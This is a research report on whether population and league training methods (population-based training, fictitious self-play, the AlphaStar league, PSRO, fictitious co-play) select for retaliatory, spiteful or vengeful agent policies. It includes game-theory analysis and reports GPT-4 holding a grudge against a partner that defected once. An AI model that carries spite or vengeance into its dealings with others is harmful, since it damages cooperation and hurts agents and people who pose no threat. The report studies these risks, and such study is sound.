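# Does population-based and league training select for retaliatory AI policies?

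## Retaliation, repeated games and the terms used here

Population training is a family of methods in which an AI agent learns by playing against a changing set of other agents: earlier versions of itself, partners with different habits, or opponents meant to find its weaknesses. A league is a population whose members have different roles and which keeps saved past versions as opponents. The simplest related method is self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, describes self-play as critical to superhuman systems such as the Go program AlphaGo. It also warns that competitive training could give AI agents conflict-prone traits such as vengefulness and spite, as evolution plausibly did to humans. In early 2025 there was little evidence either way.

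Suppose two trained agents cooperate in a repeated task until one of them slips once and takes more than its share. The other stops cooperating and never resumes, even though its partner behaves well from then on. Did training produce that reaction?

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, did something similar in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). It played a repeated game against a scripted partner that defected once and cooperated in every later round, and GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected throughout. But GPT-4 had learned mostly from human-written text, not from a league of rivals, so this kind of reaction need not come from population training. It also may not have been a reaction, because, as the researchers noted, defecting can earn the most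 against a partner who will cooperate whatever happens. We need terms to describe a policy's behaviour precisely before we can say whether training produced it.

### Policies, rewards and episodes

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions from what it has observed. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each available action. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and an episode is one complete play of the game. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used episodes of 1,000 steps. Their agents learned to maximise the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% of an immediate one. Discounting matters for retaliation because the agent gives something up now, while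 any benefit from its partner behaving better comes later.

Retaliation also requires memory. An agent that sees only the current frame of a game has little information about who harmed whom ten steps earlier, unless the harm left a visible trace. An agent whose policy takes the history of play as input can respond to earlier harm within an episode, even when its weights, the numbers that define the network, are frozen. A saved opponent can therefore still punish other agents even though it no longer learns from them.

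### Three kinds of game

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Two players each show a coin; if the coins match, one player takes a point from the other, and if they differ, the point goes the other way. In a shared-reward game all players receive the same reward, like two robots carrying a table that each score 1 if it arrives and 0 if it falls. A mixed-motive game has players whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two fishers on one lake each want the larger catch, but neither wants the lake empty. (The wider technical label is "general-sum".)

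The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small model of mixed motives. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs most common in the literature, own payoff first, the game is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation (T), the 3 the reward (R), the 1 the punishment (P) and the 0 the sucker's payoff (S). "Punishment" here is only the name for the payoff from mutual defection and doesn't imply that either player is punishing the other. In a single round, defection earns more whatever the other player does (5 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects), so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each instead of 3. Leibo and colleagues add the usual condition that 2R be greater than T + S. These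 payoffs meet it (6 against 5), so two players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other.

In a repeated game, a player can make its next move depend on what the other did. But if both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, as they would in a single game. Cooperation in the round before then can't be rewarded, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Theorists avoid this by giving the game a fixed probability of continuing after each round. A match lasts ten rounds on average if that probability is 0.9, and a hundred if it is 0.99. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, treating this number as a chance of continuing or as a discount on later payoffs makes little mathematical difference. The discount of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used in training therefore acts as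 a continuation probability.

### The named strategies

A few strategies recur in research on retaliation. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the other player's moves. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Generous Tit for Tat does the same but sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise, so it repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0. Grim, also called Grudger, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match.

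All of these are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. Apart from its opening move, four probabilities of cooperating fully describe each one, one for each outcome of that round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). The vectors below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Source code for axelrod.strategies.memoryone* from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of programs for playing the game. The other two columns are derived from the vectors and show what each implies after a single defection.

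| Strategy | CC, CD, DC, DD | Partner defects once, then always cooperates | Two copies play, one slips once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Keeps cooperating | Cooperation continues |
| Always-defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defects throughout | No cooperation to lose |
| Tit for Tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Defects once | They take turns defecting, without end |
| Generous Tit for Tat | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | Defects once, with probability 2/3 | Cooperation returns, after two more defections on average |
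| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Defects for the rest of the match | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Defects for the rest of the match | Mutual defection for the rest of the match |

The generosity of 1/3 comes from a formula: the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), here 1/3 and 1/2. It is the most forgiveness a player can offer before a stingier strategy does better against it than Tit for Tat does. (The encyclopedia's main entry says 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it prints gives a third.)

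A strategy can both retaliate and forgive. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournaments made Tit for Tat famous around 1980, credited its success to doing both. It answers a defection at once and resumes cooperating as soon as the other player cooperates. After a mistake, however, two copies of Tit for Tat can fall into alternating defections and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If errors recur over a long match, their average falls to 2.25, compared with 1 for two copies of Grim.

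The table also shows that the GPT-4 test could not distinguish Grim from Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Against a partner that defects once and then always cooperates, Win-Stay Lose-Shift responds by defecting, earns 5 because the partner has gone back to cooperating, and so keeps defecting. An observer who saw only this match would call it a grudge. A partner that defected twice in a row would distinguish the two strategies, because Win-Stay Lose-Shift returns to cooperation after mutual defection, while Grim keeps defecting.

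"Grim" can refer to two slightly different rules. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) describe it as the memory-one rule that cooperates only after mutual cooperation, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). A player following this rule keeps defecting after a mistaken defection by either player. The Axelrod library's version, Grudger, responds only to the opponent's defections, and after the first one it defects for the rest of the match. The two rules behave the same as long as neither player errs. With errors, the memory-one rule can return to cooperation if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round, but Grudger cannot once the opponent has defected.

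### Retaliation, grudge, spite and vengeful disposition

The library lists other names under which researchers have published Grudger, including Spite, Spiteful and Vengeful. These names are interchangeable as labels for a line of code that defects after a defection. But calling a trained agent spiteful would be a different claim from calling it vengeful, because we would expect the two kinds of agent to behave differently in new situations.

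Retaliation is harming another agent, or ending cooperation with it, because of what it did earlier. It can be a useful tactic when the other agent's better behaviour afterwards outweighs the retaliator's losses. A grudge is retaliation that continues even after the other agent returns to cooperation. Both terms describe behaviour, and a grudge can also be tactical, since the threat of a permanent break may deter better than the threat of a brief one.

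Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes spite towards other agents in general, spite towards a particular group, and vengefulness (or retributivism), which means valuing harm to those the agent perceives to have wronged it or broken a norm. They distinguish vengefulness from punishing for instrumental reasons. For clarity, spite here means only harming others regardless of what they did, at no gain or at a cost to oneself. A vengeful disposition is a preference for harming wrongdoers as an end in itself, even when the harm deters nobody.

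Some harm fits none of these terms. In Gathering, one of the games that Leibo and colleagues built, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam at one another. Two hits knock the rival out of the game for a while. Hitting earns no points in itself, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Agents learned to use the beam often when apples were scarce and knockouts were long, and less when apples were plentiful. This aggression was competition for apples. It wasn't retaliation, because it needed no earlier offence, and it wasn't spite, because the shooter gained from it.

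Distinguishing the rest requires deliberate tests. An agent shows spite if it harms a partner that has done nothing to it and gains no advantage from the harm. It shows a grudge if it keeps harming an offender that has returned to cooperation, though the caution about Win-Stay Lose-Shift applies here. The test for a vengeful disposition is whether the agent still harms the offender when no further interaction is possible and no third party will learn of it, since the harm then has no deterrent value. People often act vengefully by this test. A review of research on revenge, quoted by Macé and colleagues, reports that players in economic games take revenge even when they know they will not meet the partner again.

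The plain Prisoner's Dilemma is a bad setting for this test, though, because defection gives the higher payoff in a final round anyway, so a purely self-interested player and a vengeful one both defect. The test needs costly punishment, an act that lowers both the other player's payoff and the punisher's own. For example, if an agent can give up 1 point to take 3 from a partner that cheated it, after the partner's last move, a tactician keeps the point.

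An agent that gives up reward to punish in the last round may still have no preference for revenge. Tit for Tat doesn't take into account whether a round is the last, and a network that never met an announced ending in training may keep punishing out of something like habit. The evidence would be stronger if an agent clearly responded to endings in other ways, such as no longer trying to build its partner's goodwill, but still gave up reward to punish. Macé and colleagues thought in 2023 that good tests for spite had yet to be developed, and suggested examining the reasoning behind a punishment as well as the punishment itself.

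They do not want agents that never punish, since others can exploit an agent that cannot deter them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly argues that willingness to punish defectors is critical to cooperation in many settings, but it calls vengefulness a "crude instrument" for this and argues that carefully calibrated punishments would work better.

### In what sense training selects

"Selection" covers two processes in machine learning, one of which happens within a single agent. The agents of Leibo and colleagues, for example, estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation. After a step, training adjusts the network's weights to move that estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. If withholding cooperation from a defector is followed by higher reward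 than forgiving it, these updates can make withholding more likely.

The other process works on whole agents. Harper and colleagues evolved a population of 40 strategies for 500 generations. In each generation, they scored every strategy against a large collection of opponents, kept the best 10 and filled the remaining places with variants. This procedure doesn't credit particular moves. A strategy survives on its total score, so reactions that contributed nothing to that score survive with it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likens weight updates to the development of a single organism, and the copying, banning and replacing of models to natural selection among organisms. Many population methods combine weight updates with selection.

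So an agent can come out of training with a grudge that never improved its score. The grudge may have been there at the start, as with habits learned from human text, or it may have been part of a policy that scored well for other reasons. Showing that training selected for the grudge would require evidence that grudge-holding agents or moves did better than milder ones against the opponents they actually met. The best strategy depends on those opponents. Unconditional defection scores best against players who ignore the past, while never defecting is best against a field of Grims.

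## How population methods choose which policies survive

The training method determines which opponents a policy meets and what happens to it if it does badly against them. Some methods overwrite weak policies with copies of strong ones. Others never remove a policy and shape the learner only through the opponents it faces. The five methods below include both kinds.

### Population-based training

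Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, wanted a better way to tune training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a network's weights. A good value early in training may be a bad one later, and trying out values one run at a time is slow. Their method trains a whole population at once:

1. Start a set of networks, each with its own initial weights and settings. (For agents that learn from reward, they used 10 to 80.)
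2. Train all of them in parallel.
3. Every one to ten million steps, compare each network's recent score with the others'. If it is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a network drawn at random from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and continue training.
5. At the end, keep the network with the highest score.

In population-based training, a copied agent starts with everything its source has learned. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks, the method raised the best agents' average score from 93% to 106% of the human level. Some of that gain came from luck, because when one agent happened to find a good solution, copying soon spread it through the population. The agent's other habits would have spread with it. Populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable results, because copying the current leaders can trap a small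 group in a mediocre solution.

These agents each played alone, so their scores could not depend on how they treated others. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied the method to Capture the Flag, a team game in which scores could depend on this. They trained 30 agents together in two-against-two matches, choosing teammates and opponents of similar skill so that the result was uncertain. While matches were still running, the program kept updating each agent's weights based on that agent's own rewards. It also kept an Elo rating for each agent, a measure borrowed from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate each one's probability of winning.

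The program periodically estimated how a team made up only of copies of one agent would do against a team made up only of copies of another. If one agent was clearly better, its policy and settings replaced the other's. The paper's wording on the 70% threshold is loose, but presumably the better agent needed at least a 70% chance of winning. Each inherited setting then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the new copy played 1,000 games before any further change.

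The agents also inherited their rewards. Winning or losing a five-minute match was too rare a signal to learn from, so each agent had its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of game event. When a winner's policy was copied, its table was copied too, so selection acted on what agents were rewarded for as well as on what they did. If a table rewarded hurting an opponent, copying could spread that reward for as long as the agents that had it kept winning. None of the other four methods has such a direct route to a population rewarded for harm itself.

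### Fictitious self-play

In plain self-play, an agent can keep improving against its current self while forgetting how to beat earlier versions. DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar*, about an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that prefers rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, without getting better overall.

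Fictitious self-play trains one agent against its own earlier versions. At intervals, the program saves a frozen copy of the agent, and it never deletes these copies. It picks each opponent from all the saved copies with equal probability.

Suppose the collection holds one version that plays rock and a later one that plays paper, and a win scores 1 point and a loss −1. Plain self-play would switch to scissors, which beats the latest version, paper. But against the two versions together, scissors averages 0 and paper averages 0.5, so the learner keeps playing paper for now. As the collection grows, the learner switches less often, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the collection each approach a third.

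That even mix is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. As Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), the mixture of past policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, though this guarantee doesn't cover the latest policy on its own.

In a simplified StarCraft II setting, plain self-play produced a higher skill rating than fictitious self-play, 1,519 against 1,143. But its agents won an average of only 46% of games against their most difficult past version, compared with 69% for fictitious self-play.

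### The AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Fictitious self-play wastes many games here because the learner already beats most of its past versions almost every time. AlphaStar's league therefore chooses opponents less evenly and adds agents trained to find weaknesses.

Training began with networks that had learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. The league had 12 learners. For each of the game's three races (its playable factions) there was one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The basic reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The three roles differed only in whom they played, when the program saved a frozen copy, and how often it reset them to the original human-imitating network:

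| Role | Trains against | A frozen copy joins the league | Reset after saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents (self-play); 50% all past players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or often their past versions while it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
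| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to revisit, the last 15% of its games go to self-play as well.

When the learner faces past players, the program draws them by a formula. Let x be the learner's win rate against a given opponent, and let f be a function that turns x into a weight. Then:

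probability of meeting opponent B = f(x for B) / (sum of f(x) over all candidates)

The default weight on an opponent is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's probability of beating that opponent. This gives the most weight to opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger p strengthens the effect. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), gives the most weight to opponents of about the learner's own strength. Main exploiters use it when the current main agents are too strong for them to learn much from losing. Struggling main agents also use it.

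Suppose there are three past players, and the learner beats them in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by the total gives its probability:

| Learner's win rate | Equal chances (fictitious self-play) | Hardest favoured, (1 − x)² | Closest match favoured, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
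| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Half of a main agent's games come from this draw, so the hardest of the three would take up about 36% of all its games. An opponent that the learner always beats gets a weight of zero, and the two stop playing each other. The opponent stays in the league and returns to the draw if the learner starts losing to it. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the league, uses a squared weighting for main agents and league exploiters.

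Vinyals and colleagues wanted an agent that could beat every opponent, rather than one with a high average score. When all opponents are equally likely to be drawn, a learner loses little by ignoring one rare strategy that defeats it, but with the weighted draw it may face that strategy in most of its matches.

The exploiters supply such strategies. DeepMind likens them to a friend who helps a player train by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to beat everyone else. In the simplified setting, a league of main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

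Almost 900 players joined the league over 44 days. Using the published figures, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, estimated that each main agent contributed about 86 of them, and that a main exploiter was reset about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days. A reset ends an exploiter's line of learning, but its frozen copy remains in the league as an opponent. The league produced three final main agents, one for each race, which placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

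### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general procedure called Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is any method that finds a best response, the policy that earns the most against a given opponent or mix of opponents. PSRO goes as follows:

1. Give each player one policy, which acts at random.
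2. Play the available policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a move is the choice of a policy. Solve it to get a mix for each player, with a probability for every policy.
4. For each player, train a new policy against frozen opponents drawn from the other players' mixes.
5. Add the new policies to the collection and go back to step 2.

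The method outputs the whole collection of policies and the final mix. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with rock alone, the best response is paper. Paper is always the better choice in the small game between rock and paper, so the solution gives it all the weight. The best response to paper is scissors. With all three available, the solution gives each a third of the weight, and no new policy can beat that mix. Rock had no weight in the second round, but it could regain weight in the third because the method had not deleted it.

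Changing how step 3 solves the table turns PSRO into other methods. Equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play, and all the weight on the latest one gives a chain in which each policy learns to beat its predecessor. Lanctot and colleagues also tried a solver from evolutionary theory, the replicator equation:

dx_k/dt = x_k [(Ay)_k − xᵀAy]

Here x_k is the share of policy k in one player's mix x, A is that player's payoff table, and y is the other player's mix. The first term in the brackets is the policy's own payoff and the second is the average payoff of the whole mix, so a policy's share grows when it does better than average. Their version also sets a minimum share, which keeps every policy in the mix. The shares rise and fall as they would in an evolving population, but no network's weights replace another's.

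*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO has firm guarantees only in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, Lanctot and colleagues warn, responding to an equilibrium of the small game can tie the new policies to that equilibrium. This matters for retaliation because the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has several equilibria. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two Grims if the match is likely enough to continue. Which one PSRO reaches may depend on the starting policies and the solver.

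### Fictitious co-play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) studies how to train agents to work with unfamiliar partners in a version of Overcooked, a shared-reward game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Agents trained by self-play did poorly with new partners because they had only coordinated with themselves. Training a population together helped less than one might expect, since agents that share a reward and keep adapting to each other tend to converge on the same way of playing.

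Fictitious co-play has two stages. In the first, 32 agents train separately in self-play from different random starting weights, so they can develop different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The program saves three versions of each agent, one before training, one when it reaches half its final reward and one at the end, which gives 96 partners of varying skill. In the second stage, a single new agent trains with partners drawn evenly from this pool. Only the new agent's weights change, and the method produces only that agent.

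Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them, though they can still react within an episode because their networks have memory. Including the unskilled versions more than doubled the average number of soup deliveries per episode with a stand-in for a human partner, from 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained versions to 10.6 with the full method.

### Selection by copying and selection by choice of opponents

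Only population-based training deletes policies that do badly and replaces them with copies of better ones, much as Harper and colleagues did when they evolved Prisoner's Dilemma strategies. The other four methods keep every policy they save. A league selects mostly by choosing the learner's opponents, and the remaining selection comes from the learner's own weight updates.

| Method | What is ranked | Who is copied over whom | Are opponents frozen? |
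|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training (2017) | Each agent's own score | Top 20% over bottom 20% | No opponents |
| Capture the Flag | Pairs of agents, by estimated chance of winning | The better agent over the worse | No, all keep learning |
| Fictitious self-play | Nothing | Nobody | Yes |
| AlphaStar league | Opponents, by how often they beat the learner | Nobody, but exploiters restart from the human-imitating network | Past players yes, current main agents no |
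| Policy-Space Response Oracles | Policies, by payoff in the table (with some solvers) | Nobody | Yes |
| Fictitious co-play | Nothing | Nobody | Yes |

If a policy loses points by holding grudges, copying eventually replaces its weights with those of a better scorer. A frozen pool keeps the policy despite its low score, and every learner that meets it still has to cope with its grudges. Training against a frozen pool could therefore keep teaching learners to expect retaliation long after retaliation stopped raising the scores of policies that use it. The learners need not become retaliatory themselves, since the best response to a policy that holds grudges may be to avoid provoking it.

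Copying a network that is good at something else can also spread its retaliatory behavior. When selection works through the choice of opponents instead, each of the learner's reactions is tested separately, whenever an opponent triggers it. Training puts little direct pressure on reactions that no opponent triggers.

Some systems combine the two. When Han and colleagues rebuilt the AlphaStar league at Tencent with less computing power, exploiters that kept restarting from the human-imitating network could not catch up with the main agent. The team added exploiters that restart from the earlier exploiter with the best record against the main agent. This introduced inheritance into the league, but several strong exploiters with similar strategies could then join in quick succession and disrupt the main agent's training. Another type of exploiter starts from an ancestor that wins 20% to 50%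 of its games against the main agent, which preserves more lineages.

### Later variants and current uses

Huang, Wu and colleagues, a different Tencent team, reimplemented AlphaStar and found that its exploiters also gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent (*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, 2023). They attribute this to the exploiters searching freely through all strategies, which gives them little chance of finding a flaw in a strong opponent.

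ROA-Star gave each exploiter a goal, which was a strategy taken from human games that described what to build and in what order. One group of exploiters got the strategies with which the main agent won most often, and restarted from the main agent's latest weights, so it too relied on copying. A second group got strategies that the main agent carried out poorly, and restarted from the network trained to imitate humans. Each exploiter kept its goal until its next reset. ROA-Star also learned to predict what its opponent was building. It used 64 graphics processors per learner, where AlphaStar had used 256 cores of Google's AI chips, and it won 35 games and lost 30 against four professional players.

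Researchers still use these methods widely. For autonomous racing, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of opponents from the learner's own past versions and the rest from a fixed league of 20 policies. Four of those policies learned only to drive fast laps and take no account of opponents. In the experiments, agents trained together learned to coordinate with each other, but this did not carry over to other drivers. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes prioritised sampling as a way to avoid playing past opponents that are too weak or too strong to learn from.

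The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a rated league of fixed size, a set of deliberately flawed players and saved past versions of itself. Those past versions are frozen, but they can see what happened in earlier hands, so they could in principle retaliate against the learner in later ones.

Researchers have now applied both kinds of selection to language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) follows the 2017 method. Several copies of a model train in parallel on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and the program scores them on separate validation data. It can then replace a weaker copy's weights with a stronger copy's, blend the two copies' settings, and randomly change the blended settings. The procedure involves no opponents, so it doesn't directly reward treating another agent well or badly. A retaliatory habit learned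 from human text could still spread, but only if the copy that had it also solved tasks well.

Other researchers have put language models inside the PSRO loop. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses the loop to develop problem-solving rules. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write each best response as a program. The prompt contained the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the current mix or a summary of them. In most versions, the model revised its program after seeing how it scored.

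Hennes and colleagues tested the results in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs. The best version scored 122 on a measure that subtracts the worst loss from the average result, while standard PSRO with neural networks scored −532. The version with the most powerful search was the hardest to exploit, but its average result was only 51, compared with 160 for the best all-round version. They attribute the lower average to the choice of opponents, because weak players have little weight in the mix and the search gets little reward for learning to exploit them.

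In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) evolved the rule that sets the mix of opponents. Their system keeps a population of programs for solving the payoff table, favours the better ones as parents and has a language model rewrite them. A program's score depends on how hard the resulting strategies are to exploit in a few training games. Selection by copying therefore acts on the matchmaking rule, which in turn selects policies by setting their opponents. The winning programs had gained complicated parts that suited the training games, and simpler versions did better on new games.

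Retaliation is easier to study in policies written as code, because a rule such as "after one defection, never cooperate again" would be visible in the program. Finding such a rule in a neural network takes behavioural tests of the kind described earlier.

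## Why retaliation earns nothing in two-player zero-sum and shared-reward training

Whether a league would favour a retaliatory rule such as Grim depends first on the game's payoffs. AlphaStar's agents received 1 point per win and −1 per loss, and with payoffs like these retaliation cannot earn anything from an opponent who plays well. Retaliation also rarely raises an agent's reward in a shared-reward cooking game, because the punisher loses exactly as much as its partner. Much of the best-known league and partner training used these two kinds of game, so it is weak evidence about what leagues produce when retaliation could be rewarded.

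### Threats in a two-player zero-sum game

The argument rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give it in this form, for any finite zero-sum game between two players:

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = V

Here A is the table of player one's payoffs, and x and y are the players' mixed strategies, the probabilities with which they choose their moves. The left side is the highest average payoff that player one can guarantee, whatever player two does. The middle is the lowest limit that player two can put on player one's average payoff. Both equal V, the value of the game.

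Suppose the two play T rounds and remember everything that happens.

1. Player one can use its optimal mix in every round and ignore the past. It then expects at least V per round, or T × V in total, however player two reacts.
2. Player two can use its own optimal mix in every round, and player one then expects at most T × V.
3. Now player one makes a threat: let me have more than V per round, or I will punish you. Giving in costs player two more than V per round. Ignoring the threat and playing the optimal mix costs it at most V per round, even while player one carries out the punishment.
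4. Player two therefore does better to ignore the threat, and T rounds are worth exactly T times as much as one.

Discounting later rounds changes the total but none of the steps.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player can guarantee itself only 1 point per round, by always defecting, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. A retaliator can threaten to take away the 2-point difference. A two-player zero-sum game has no such margin, because if one player gets more than V, the other gets less than it could have guaranteed itself.

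A StarCraft II match is one long game rather than a series of identical rounds, but the theorem still applies if we treat each complete plan of play as a single move. Good plans react to what the opponent does, but each reaction is the best way to continue from that point, and its value doesn't depend on deterring the opponent.

A learner that always retaliates can gain an advantage over a flawed opponent, such as a saved policy in the league that wrongly backs off whenever it takes damage. This advantage is unlikely to shape the learner for long, because AlphaStar's weighted sampling of opponents stops matching a learner with an opponent it always beats.

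### A punisher in matching pennies

In the coin game known as matching pennies, let the player who wins on a match, the matcher, show heads with probability p, and let its opponent show heads with probability q. The matcher's expected payoff per round is:

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If either player shows heads half the time, this is zero whatever the other does, so the value of the game is 0.

Suppose the matcher mixes evenly until it loses a round, then "punishes" its opponent by showing heads with probability 0.7 in the next one. Against an even mixer, its expected payoff in that round is 0.4 × 0 = 0, the same as if it had kept mixing evenly. An exploiter trained against this matcher learns to show tails in those rounds, which lowers the matcher's expected payoff to 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4.

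Punishing also leads to more punishing, because the matcher loses 70% of its punishing rounds and punishes again after each loss. If s is the long-run share of punishing rounds, then s = 0.7s + 0.5(1 − s), which gives s = 0.625. The exploiter gains an average of 0.4 in each punishing round and nothing in the rest, so it averages 0.25 per round overall. It would finish ahead in more than 90% of 100-round matches, well above the 70% win rate at which AlphaStar's league saved a copy of a main exploiter.

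The saved copy becomes a hard opponent, so the weighted draw keeps selecting it to play the matcher. Against tails, the matcher's payoff is 1 − 2p, which rises as p falls, so weight updates move p down from 0.7. If p drops below 0.5, an exploiter can win by showing heads instead. The matcher cannot be exploited only when p is 0.5, and by then the punishment has disappeared. If every opponent in the pool mixed evenly, nothing would push p in either direction.

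Real training only approximates this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess and Go, but can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker. Even very strong agents can remain far from the minimax ideal. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent, DORA, without human data on a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game of conquest on a map of Europe. DORA averaged about 78% of the points against top human players. The team then froze DORA and trained a copy of its networks to beat it, and this exploiter won 90.5% of games. We can therefore infer from the argument which way training pushes a retaliatory habit, but a given agent may still have one when training ends.

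### Hostility, exploitation and idle habits

Zero-sum training teaches an agent to harm opponents that have done nothing to it, because every point the opponent loses is a point the agent gains. Like the beam-firing in Gathering, this hostility isn't a grudge, since it doesn't depend on what the opponent has done, or spite, since the agent benefits from it. An agent might carry the hostility into a mixed-motive game, where it would be destructive, but we can't tell from its zero-sum play whether it will.

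Some play in these games looks like retaliation but only exploits an opening. Suppose an opponent in StarCraft II raids the agent's base, leaving its own undefended, and the agent attacks at once. The agent may be retaliating for the raid, or it may only be exploiting the opening. To distinguish these explanations, one could test whether the agent changes its play when the opponent does damage but leaves no opening, as a retaliator would, or when the opponent leaves an opening without having done any damage, as an exploiting agent would.

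The argument also doesn't cover behaviour that never affects the result. Once a match is safely won, an agent rewarded only for winning gets the same reward whether it finishes the game quickly or first destroys everything the opponent owns. Training then favours neither, so the agent may keep whatever habit it started with or drift at random.

### Punishing a partner who shares the reward

In a shared-reward game, any punishment that lowers the partner's reward lowers the punisher's by the same amount. Suppose a punishment lowers the shared reward by c points now, and the partner's better behaviour afterwards adds g points on each of the next n steps. Ignoring discounting, the punishment increases total reward only if n × g is greater than c. If the partner doesn't react within the episode, g is zero and the punisher loses c points.

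In Overcooked, a cook might stop working for a while because its partner keeps blocking a doorway. If the pair makes one fewer delivery as a result, both cooks lose the same reward. The partner had nothing to gain by blocking the doorway. It either lacked skill or followed a different convention about who steps aside, so the punishment had no incentive to offset. At most, stopping work could tell the partner that something was wrong, and a signal that sacrificed less reward would do that just as well.

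Fictitious co-play makes a useful reaction even less likely. Its frozen partners can react within an episode, but they trained only with copies of themselves, so they had little incentive to learn to respond to a protest.

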